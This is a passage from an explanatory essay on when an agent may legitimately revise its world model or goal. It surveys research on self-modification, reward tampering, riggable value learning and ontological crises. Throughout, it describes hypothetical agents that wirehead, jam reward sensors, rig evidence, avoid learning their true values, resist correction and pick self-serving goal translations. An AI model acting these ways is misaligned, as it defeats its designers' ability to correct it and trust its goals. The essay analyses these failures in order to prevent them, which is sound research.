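Requiring proofs creates a further difficulty, because a machine that hands control to a successor would ideally have a guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that could prove such a statement for every P would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot affirm even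 the soundness of its own reasoning before the change, and mentions restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is also more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

### Present standards and foresight

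An agent may judge the future by its present standards and still fail to foresee how it will behave after a change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates these two requirements. In its formal model, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and either its next policy or its next utility function. The paper compares three agents.

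The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It does best by switching to a function that gives the maximum score to everything. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself, and so may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent scores the future by its present function and predicts its actions from the policies it will actually have. It maximises

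V = E[ Σ γᵏ · u_now(history up to step k) ]

where γ is the discount factor and the expectation covers the histories that those successive policies would produce. If the realistic agent's first policy maximises this value, then every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original standard.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command, but the realistic agent keeps playing because it predicts that a successor satisfied with any move would lose games.

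The same distinction applies to a change of model. In the table below, each robot rates keeping model A, switching to B and switching to C. A's forecast for C's plan is 0.35.

| Robot | Judges outcomes with | Expects to act on | Keep A | Switch to B | Switch to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The model it would then have | The model it would then have | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ignorant | A | A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
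| Realistic | A | The model it would then have | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considered the "Simpleton Gambit", a bargain in which an agent receives maximal utility forever in return for becoming a simpleton that always takes the same action. Heinisch at first favoured an agent that adds up whatever utility it will experience at each step, and this agent accepts the bargain if the immediate loss is small enough. A commenter proposed an agent that judges by its current utility function but foresees that another function will choose its later actions, and this agent refuses the bargain.

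Another comment gave a small example. An agent makes two moves, each either a or b. It values the sequence aa at 10, ab at −1, ba at 0 and bb at 1. Between the moves, a program will swap the values of aa and ab. An agent without foresight plays a, hoping for 10, and then plays b because ab is now worth 10 to it. It scores −1 by its original values. An agent with foresight plays b first, knowing that it will play b again, and scores 1.

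### What the 2016 result assumes

Everitt and Filan's theorem improves on Hibbard's earlier proof that some optimal policy never modifies itself. They show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifying actions will do, and that neither its utility nor its predictions about the environment depend on which modifications it has made, apart from their effects on its actions. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might act badly in circumstances that the agent expects never to meet.

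The theorem also doesn't let the agent change its beliefs. An agent in this model learns by updating one fixed probability distribution over what it will observe, and the authors do not count such learning as self-modification. One can still apply the result to a new world model by treating the model as a new policy, since a robot with a different model acts differently. The robot may then adopt the new model only if the resulting actions are optimal according to its old beliefs. That excludes B, but it also excludes any better model that would lead to actions that aren't optimal according to those beliefs.

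Everitt, Filan and colleagues list related drawbacks. A realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist correction. If its designers meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about their values, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. The robot that always starts in the kitchen would then never find out about the hall.

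### When the reward depends on the model

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study belief-based rewards. Following Hibbard, they feed the agent's belief state into its reward function. In their grid world, the agent sees the diamonds accurately before anything corrupts its view, so it can keep track of where they really are, and a fake diamond earns it nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the belief states correctly.

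Changing the model can make that interpretation wrong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that record the same belief as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). An agent rewarded by these numbers would start undoing its earlier work after switching from one model to the other. They call this time-inconsistency and ask what the agent will do if it can predict the switch.

They answer with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. An arrow marks only a possible influence, so the diagrams can rule out an incentive but not prove that one exists.

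One agent takes the coming change to its model into account. In its diagram, a path runs from its first action to its next model, and then to its second action. From there it runs to the belief state that the agent's present model would form after the second action, and then to the reward that its present reward function would give for that belief. The agent can therefore steer its later behaviour by altering or protecting the next model. According to Claim 8, such an agent may have a reason to preserve its model. It could also protect its goal by updating the reward function to match the new model, which is a form of goal translation.

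The other agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. Its designers also have it assume that its future selves will not treat their own models as evidence about the world. In its diagram, no arrow runs from the next model to the second action, so the path is broken. Claim 9 is that this agent has no reason to influence its model, whether to flatter itself or to block a revision.

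Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. A real robot could easily violate the second assumption. If the family reads the robot's map on a phone and keeps the dog out of rooms marked clean, the map affects the floors directly, and even the second agent could gain by altering it.

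The two agents correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016, but the later paper presents the ignorant one more favorably. Its indifference, which had looked like a risk of self-damage, now lets a user correct it. Everitt and colleagues weigh the same trade-off for reward functions and conclude that the choice depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than openness to correction. For world models, the second agent solves only part of the problem, because it will accept either B or C if its training produces it. Whatever does the training still needs a way to tell B and C apart.

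### When the current model is the worse one

The realistic robot in the table rejects C as well as B. With C, it would wait for the dog to pass before cleaning. A contains no dog, so the robot sees the wait as lost time and expects 0.35 instead of 0.40. C fits the robot's record far better than A does, but the test doesn't use the record. The robot uses only A to evaluate what C would lead it to do.

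The main objection to the second view is that an agent that judges every change by its current model will protect that model's errors along with its goal. Such an agent benefits least when its model most needs revision. The 2016 theorem guarantees that a realistic agent will be conservative in this way.

The objection doesn't apply to ordinary learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the decision. Janina Hosiasson had published a proof in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had one in his unpublished notes (Pettigrew, 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*).

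Suppose the robot has to decide whether to clean the hall. It gets a reward of 1 for cleaning a dirty hall or skipping a clean one, and 0 otherwise. It thinks the hall has a 0.3 chance of being dirty, so it would skip the hall and expect 0.7. If it first checks its dirt sensor, which is right nine times in ten, and acts on the reading, it expects 0.9. The robot calculates both figures with its current model, so checking the sensor first is better according to that model.

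In general, let s be the possible states, e the possible results of looking, and a the available actions. The two values are:

Deciding now: max over a of [ Σₑ Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · u(a, s) ]

Looking first: Σₑ max over a of [ Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · u(a, s) ]

The two lines differ only in the position of the maximum. In the first, the agent picks one action for all results, and in the second it picks the best action for each result. The second value can never be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same action for every result.

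The proof uses the second view's way of valuing beliefs. As Pettigrew explains, the practical value of a set of beliefs in a given state of the world is the utility, in that state, of the option those beliefs lead the agent to choose. B therefore gets no credit for forecasting 0.9.

### Why a new architecture falls outside the theorem

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the assumptions behind Good's proof. The agent's observation must not change what it observes. Skyrms's example is a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it works. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. A prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he sees would be better off not looking. An agent that expected to respond to evidence by adopting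 a flattering model would be in much the same position.

Whether an agent accepts free information also depends on its decision theory. An agent that rates actions partly by what they are evidence for may refuse a free look inside a box, because looking would lead it to make a choice that is evidence of bad contents. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz rejects as plainly false the unrestricted claim that agents should never refuse free information.

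The proof fails at an earlier step when an architecture is replaced. Good sums over a single list of states, each with a probability before and after the evidence. A has no states for the dog's position, so no observation can lead from A to C by Bayes' rule. Rebuilding a model also usually takes resources, which the proof doesn't account for.

Skyrms extends the theorem a long way, to cases where the agent cannot say in advance what it will learn or how. He requires only that the agent regard the coming change as a legitimate way of acquiring information. Formally, for any statement q,

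P(q | my later probabilities will be p*) = p*(q)

If the robot learned that it would later put the probability that the hall is dirty at 0.8, it would put it at 0.8 now. Its present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The dirt sensor meets this condition. It has a 0.34 chance of raising the probability of dirt to about 0.79 and a 0.66 chance of lowering it to about 0.05, so the average is still 0.3. The expected score nevertheless rises from 0.7 to 0.9. So a robot's ability to predict that a revision will raise its forecast utility is not by itself a sign of wishful thinking. It should worry if it can predict which way the revision will move the probability of a particular fact. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) shows that, when there are finitely many possibilities, a hidden learning process must satisfy a principle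 of this kind to avoid foreseeably harmful decisions.

Adopting B violates the condition, because the robot can predict that B will lower its probability for dirt out of sight whatever it observes. Adopting C may violate it too. Once the robot has written C down, it can calculate how C would change its probability for dirt in the kitchen, and a robot that still trusts only A would see that change as unjustified. For facts about the dog, the robot has no earlier probability to compare with the new one. The condition works better on a search that has not begun. A robot that plans to adopt the most flattering model should expect the search to favour clean kitchens over dirty ones, while a robot that plans to adopt whichever model fits best need not expect this.

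### Letting the agent doubt its current model

The robot can escape this conservatism if it treats A as probably true instead of certainly true. It then rates each plan by its average utility under the competing models, as it could with the tied models A and D. Suppose that C forecasts 0.7 for its own plan and 0.3 for A's. If p is the probability of C, and A is the only alternative, C's plan is better when

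0.35(1 − p) + 0.7p > 0.40(1 − p) + 0.3p

This simplifies to p > 1/9. The threshold is low because switching loses the robot only 0.05 if A is right but gains it 0.4 if C is right. Suppose B forecasts 0.9 for its own plan and 0.3 for A's. Switching to B's plan would lose the robot 0.2 if A were right and gain it 0.6 if B were right, so B's probability must be above 1/4.

The record supplies the actual probabilities. By total description length, C is four bits better than A and B is ten bits worse.

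| Proposed switch | Loss if A is right | Gain if the new model is right | Probability needed | Probability from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.05 | 0.40 | More than 1/9 | 16/17 |
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.60 | More than 1/4 | 1/1025 |

C passes easily. At these probabilities, the robot expects about 0.68 from C's plan and 0.31 from A's. B fails because, when the robot compares A with B, it expects 0.20 from B's plan and 0.40 from A's.

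The calculation also gives the robot a probability for A and for C, so Good's theorem applies again to the choice between them, and the robot can work out the value of a test. A free, conclusive test would add the most to expected utility, about 0.044, if C's probability were exactly 1/9. At 16/17 it would add only 0.003, so the robot may reasonably act on C without waiting.

Flattering predictions still have some influence, because the probability a model needs falls as its predicted gain rises. A model can predict a larger gain by forecasting success for its own plan or disaster for the current one. The robot's utility lies between 0 and 1, so B could not predict a gain above 1 and would always need a probability of more than 1/6. Without an upper limit on utility, B could pass with the present record by predicting a gain of just over 204.8. An agent of this kind therefore needs a bounded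 utility function, or some other protection against improbable models that predict enormous rewards.

This version of the second view depends on the first, because it overrides the current model with probabilities based on how well each model fits the record and how long its description is. The robot therefore still has to choose a description language and decide when to stop searching. It also has to score both models' outcomes by one goal, which is straightforward when the goal is the share of clean floor but may not be when only one of the models can express the goal.

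Doubt also helps only with models the robot has already thought of. Before it thought of C, it had no forecasts from C to use in the calculation. It could reserve some probability for models it has not thought of, but it could not work out which plan would be best under them. It might estimate the value of searching for a new model from how often its past searches have found one that fits better, but it would have to assume that the next search will resemble the earlier ones.

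## Third view: rule out revisions whose result the agent can steer

Under Skyrms's condition, a foreseeable shift in belief, such as the one model B would bring, is a warning sign. The third view turns this warning sign into a test, by which a revision is legitimate if the agent's choices about what to do or where to look cannot shift the conclusion it should expect to reach. Unlike current-model evaluation, which is based on whether the change will lead to good results, this test applies to the process of inquiry, and the agent can run it before the inquiry starts.

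### Conservation of expected evidence

Let h be a hypothesis and o something the agent may or may not observe. Before looking, a Bayesian agent expects its later probability for h to be, on average,

P(o) · P(h | o) + P(not o) · P(h | not o)

The first term is the probability that h and o are both true, and the second is the probability that h is true and o is not. They add up to P(h), so the average of the beliefs that an inquiry may produce must equal the present belief. The same holds for any number of possible observations.

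*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong post, gave the result its popular name and illustrates it with a witch trial. The court treated the accused as guilty if she fled, and also if she stayed, because the devil must have detained her. Fleeing and staying cannot both be evidence of guilt. If either would justify a higher probability of guilt, the court should have held that probability before it looked. The result predates the post, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* credits it to work by Goldstein in 1983.

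Suppose the robot is deciding between model A and model D, which adds a variable for the day of the week. D's better fit to the record exactly makes up for its greater length, so the robot gives each model a probability of 0.5. D forecasts twice the utility, so the robot has a motive to favour it. A fair inquiry would be to take one reading next Saturday, when heavy dirt has a probability of 0.8 under D and 0.2 under A. If the robot finds heavy dirt, its probability for D will rise to 0.8, and if it doesn't, that probability will fall to 0.2. The robot considers the two results equally likely, so the average of its possible final probabilities for D is still 0.5.

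Now suppose the robot takes hundreds of readings, keeps a handful that are nine times as probable under D as under A, and deletes the rest. It applies Bayes' rule to the handful as if it had taken no other readings, and ends up giving D a probability of 0.9. If it takes enough readings to find such a handful whichever model is true, it will reach 0.9 every time.

The robot did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong likelihoods, because it ignored how it chose the readings. A Bayesian who saw only those readings and knew how the robot had picked them would realize that it was certain to find such readings under either model, and would stay at 0.5. Nobody can rig the expected conclusion of an agent that accounts for everything it knows, including how its evidence was selected. So the test is useful for agents whose update rule leaves something out, which probably means any agent with limited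 memory and computing power.

The average has to use the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knows that D is true expects the fair inquiry to end with the probability for D at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and someone who knows that A is true expects 0.32. *What's BLUF?*, a forum post on forecasting, gives the example of an unusually effective vaccine, for which estimates should mostly rise as studies accumulate. So if an inspector sees the robot's probability for D climb month after month, that doesn't show that the robot is rigging the inquiry.

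### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter rule, the reflection principle:

P(h | my later probability for h will be r) = r

Skyrms's condition has the same form. An agent that obeys the principle also passes the test of averages, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and becomes certain of D on heads and of A on tails. The average is 0.5, so the robot passes. But the coin gives no evidence about dirt, so learning that the robot will become certain of D should leave the probability of D at 0.5, whereas reflection requires it to be 1.

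Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates reflection can be led, one bet at a time, into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to reflection, including one about a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take the drug should not already be 99% sure they can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the objections resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his judgement.

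Briggs shows that reflection follows from the probability rules if the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and that its evidence will be true. Otherwise it should correct for the error it expects:

P(h | my later probability for h will be r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which r will exceed the probability the evidence supports. In the rigged inquiry, r is 0.9 and the evidence supports 0.5, so D is 0.4 and the robot's present belief stays at 0.5. On Briggs's account, the losing bets reveal justified doubt about one's future judgement, which is a lesser fault than incoherence.

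Another of Briggs's examples is closer to a change of architecture. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and expects to finish it 90% sure that God exists. If the training would ruin the student's standards of evidence, the prediction is no reason to believe anything now. If it would teach the student to recognize a kind of evidence they currently miss, they should already be 90% sure. The foreseen shift is the same in both cases. It shows that the present and expected beliefs cannot both be right, but the student needs other grounds to decide which is wrong. This difficulty seems to apply to the third view too, since a robot that expects a new architecture to change its beliefs is in the student's position.

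### Learning what to value

The same test applies to an agent that learns its goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that such an agent already has values while it learns new ones, and may use the old ones to influence what it learns. He calls this motivated value selection. An agent that learns by asking people questions could try to get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or slanting the question.

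His example, "cake or death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, at one unit of utility per cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. Under current-model evaluation, it judges the results of asking by its present, divided values. Half the time it would bake a cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask, even though it is supposed to learn its goal.

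If the agent judges each result by the values it would then have, the value of asking rises to 2, the average of 1 and 3. But a second problem appears if the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leaves it evenly split and expecting 1.5, so it avoids asking.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

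E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct)

If an agent obeys this rule and knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right. It then assigns no value to deaths, so it gains nothing by not asking.

An agent can satisfy this rule and still prefer to avoid reliable information about the right value. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It expects to make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the right value is the hard one, it will make one of the hard thing, for a value of 1. So it would rather not hear this, although hearing it leaves cake and death equally likely and the averages unchanged. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as the fact that death is easy. He is unsure how to build an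 agent that meets this stronger condition, and whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

He also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent receives a constant that cancels the gain or loss it expected from the change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present values.

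### A rule about which actions are allowed

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* builds a version of Armstrong's rule into an agent that learns its utility function from reward. The agent keeps two sets of probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any damage to its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function assigns r to that state, given the agent's uncertainty about which function is true. The agent may take an action only if

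B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. If it jams its reward sensor at 1, B(1 | s) becomes 1, but C(1 | s) stays lower unless the agent was already sure that the state deserved a 1. The designer does not have to list the ways of tampering in advance.

Conservation follows in one line. The agent's average later probability for a utility function u is

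Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

where the sum runs over the rewards. When B and C agree, they cancel, and what remains adds up to C(u), the probability the agent began with.

In the paper's chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1. It would treat a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1. With the constraint, the agent values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and prefers the neutral position.

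An agent can satisfy this constraint and still learn the opposite of the truth. If the two functions were equally likely, the agent could rewire its sensor to swap 1 and −1 without changing the probability of either reward, and then become certain of the false function. The paper counts this swap as permitted even at odds of two to one. That looks like a mistake, because the agent would then observe a 1 after a loss with probability 2/3, when the rule requires 1/3. The agent gains nothing from the swap in the paper's setting, where it acts only once, but it may gain a good deal if it can act again after learning its goal.

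### Rigging a process and influencing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, separate two properties that a learning process can have. It is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out facts about its environment that settle the goal. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ), linking each possible environment μ to reward functions R, such that

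P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where h is the agent's complete history and the sum runs over the environments. The agent's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but they have no effect on the link between μ and R.

In their example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor adopts the goal recommended by the first parent they ask. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

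| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the second row, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so the link would have to give banking probability 1 in this environment. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so the link would have to give banking probability 0. No fixed link can do both, so the child's choice of parent partly determines the answer.

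In a second chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to having the other side win. Either way, there is an even chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Riggable processes are worse. Suppose the child's reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. In the third row of the table, the child asks the mother and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking her is worse under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under every goal it might learn. With any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals would lead the agent to accept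 such a loss.

They also prove that, over a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals and so the same best behaviour. The chess agent that swaps its goals must therefore have an uninfluenceable counterpart that does the same. A counterpart's goals can also be odd mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So even an uninfluenceable process needs a sensible link between facts and goals.

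### Learning what would have happened

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing its evidence to a hypothetical past. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal, but one told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. An agent told to pursue what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on can still write a message, but that message is not evidence about its goal.

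An experiment tested the idea in a small grid where the agent can fetch money or a stethoscope, and can first visit either parent. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent takes its goal to be whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, and that goal is correct by assumption in the experiment.

| Situation | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
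|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother for an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second situation, the agent knows what its parents would say and avoids hearing it, as in "cake or death". The third process is unriggable, but the agent loses more than half its apparent score because it picks the more convenient source.

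In Claim 4, Everitt and colleagues analyse what incentives remain for an agent that learns the intended reward function directly from data its user provides. They assume that the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, reveal nothing else about how the world behaves, and do not enter into the reward. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In Claim 5, they make matching assumptions and conclude that the counterfactual agent's only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the one it would have had.

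An agent that wants information may still get it by bad means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Similarly, a robot unsure about model C might let the dog loose at night to see where the dirt falls. The family would have good reason to object, even though the robot's inquiry was fair.

The agent that learns directly also depends heavily on its starting assumptions. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relate to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relation. If the designer assumes a rational user, the agent will misread data it has corrupted. The counterfactual agent avoids this problem if it can learn how its reward function would have developed, but both approaches can take a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while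 it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to decide a great deal in advance.

### When the new model contains new hypotheses

Everything in the child's table depends on the child's beliefs, so the same rule for choosing a career is riggable under one belief and uninfluenceable under another. A child who could choose its own world model could pass the test by adopting one in which the parents always agree and then asking only the mother. The test therefore needs a set of possible environments, and probabilities for them, that the agent did not choose to suit itself, and a new architecture may change both the set and the probabilities.

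Suppose the robot gives A and D a probability of 0.5 each and then thinks of C. Based on total description length, it now gives about 0.89 to C and 0.06 each to A and D, though it has observed nothing new. It had no earlier probability for C, so there is no average to conserve. Briggs's results don't apply here, because they assume that the agent has probabilities for the relevant statements both before and after the change.

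Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories. Bayes' rule doesn't specify what probability to give a hypothesis that the agent has just invented. The robot could have reserved a probability of, say, 0.1 for "something else". But nobody can calculate how well "something else" predicts the record, so that figure would be a guess. If the robot took C's probability only from this reserve, C could never get more than 0.1, even though it makes the record 256 times as probable as A does.

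In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, the rule that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. The robot's move to C obeys this rule, since A and D were equally probable before and remain so. But the rule does not determine how much probability a new possibility gets. If the robot had thought of B instead and given it 0.9, leaving 0.05 each for A and D, it would also have obeyed the rule.

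The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality either, because a new idea can give an agent reason to change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the robot thinks the hall and the kitchen are equally likely to be dirty tonight. When it first conceives of a dog, it may realise that the bowl it has been steering around in the kitchen is the dog's, and it should then think the kitchen is more likely to be dirty. They conclude that there is no general notion of a conservative change when awareness grows.

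The robot can still apply part of the test if it reconstructs what it would have believed had it thought of the new model before its record began. With A, C and D on the list, their description lengths would have given them starting probabilities of about 0.76, 0.05 and 0.19. The record then raises C from 0.05 to 0.89. Other records would have lowered it, and C's average probability over all possible records is still 0.05, so the reconstructed inquiry passes. With A, B and D on the list instead, B would have started at about 0.44 and fallen to about 0.0005, so a robot that gives B 0.9 cannot have got that figure from the evidence.

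The reconstruction takes its starting probabilities from the first view, and the robot wrote C after seeing the record, so it could have tailored C to fit. New observations are a better check because the robot cannot have tailored C to dirt that has not yet fallen. Once C has a probability, any further inquiry into whether A or C is right must also conserve the average.

The search for new models is harder to protect. *Proper value learning through indifference* warns that an agent learning its values could steer them in the direction it prefers by adjusting its own architecture and updating process, perhaps just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence. That order can greatly affect the conclusions of an agent that only approximates Bayesian updating, though it doesn't affect those of an exact Bayesian. The programmers might not notice, because a capable agent may understand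 better than they do how its updating will turn out.

The envelope idea could be used here too, with the robot adopting the model that a fixed search would have found in a record gathered by a fixed policy. Running that search on an existing record is feasible. Working out what record the robot would have gathered under another policy is harder, because that requires a world model, and the only one the robot has is the one under review.

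## Fourth view: require the goal to keep its meaning across the change

An agent can choose an accurate model by a fair process and still cheat when it translates its old goal into the new model's terms. Suppose the cleaning robot adopts model C because it fits the record best. The robot's goal, written for model A, is to have as many rooms as possible clean in the evening. But C tracks the people and the dog instead of rooms, so the robot has to restate its goal in terms of their routes before it can plan.

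| Reading of "clean rooms" | Best plan under C | Forecast utility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the usual routes that are free of dirt | Wait for the dog to pass, then clean | 0.7 |
| Share of this evening's steps that land on clean floor | Clean one route and shut the doors to the rest | 1.0 |

Both readings give the right score for every recorded evening, because the doors always stood open and everyone took their usual routes. If the robot picks the second reading because it scores higher, the revision is self-serving, even though C is accurate and the robot chose it on evidence alone. This is close to what Herd and colleagues call representation hacking, except that the model stays accurate and only the link between the goal and the model changes.

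On the fourth view, a revision is legitimate only if the goal keeps its meaning, so that the agent wants the same things from the world after the change as before. The agent therefore needs a way to translate its goal from the old ontology into the new one. Hibbard's method matches specifications to a learned model but doesn't determine which match to use when there are several.

### De Blanc's method

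*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so if it switches to a quantum ontology, which may not refer to atoms at all, its goal no longer has a clear definition. It has to resolve this ontological crisis before it can make plans.

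His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a table T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a table Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method has four steps.

1. Construct a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the same in the other direction.
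2. Use the old model to imitate the new one. Translate a new state into old terms with φ, predict the result of an action with the old model, and translate the prediction back with ψ. Then use the new model to imitate the old one in the same way, and compare the observations that the two models predict.
3. Measure each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode what one distribution produces with a code designed for the other. Choose the φ and ψ with the smallest total:

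Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(Z₁ ‖ Z₀φ) + D(Z₀ ‖ Z₁ψ)

where x runs over the actions.

4. Give each new state s the average utility of its old counterparts t:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it wants to stand at the right end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several maps that no small change would improve, and the table gives the best map from ten runs. The last row adds a second goal for comparison.

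| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old counterpart | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

To see how the method scores these maps, suppose the agent is on new square 1 and steps right. φ takes new square 1 to old square 1, and the old model predicts a move to old square 2. ψ takes old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715, and otherwise nearly always to new square 3. The step actually leads to new square 2, so the mismatch is log₂(1/0.715), or about 0.48 bits. A step right from new square 5 leaves the agent where it is in both models, and the mismatch is zero.

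The method preserves what actions do and what the agent observes. With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end of the corridor, as most people would expect. The method chooses a map by minimising a total that leaves out utility, so the agent can't influence the choice as long as it uses the map with the lowest total.

### Where the map is arbitrary

The middle square has no exact counterpart in the old corridor. An agent that wanted old square 2 would value the middle square at 0.503, and nothing about the corridor makes that figure right or wrong. Flipping both corridors end to end gives another pair of maps with exactly the same total, and under those maps the middle square would be worth 0.496. The difference is trivial here, but a tie between pairs of maps can matter a great deal in other cases.

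Suppose the robot's old and new models both include the patch behind the wardrobe, which the robot can neither observe nor clean. The patch seldom changes, and is as likely to go from dusty to clean as from clean to dusty. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of the states. A map that sends "dusty" to "dusty" therefore scores the same as one that sends "dusty" to "clean". If the robot's goal includes the patch and the robot thinks the patch is probably dusty, it can raise its forecast by choosing the second map.

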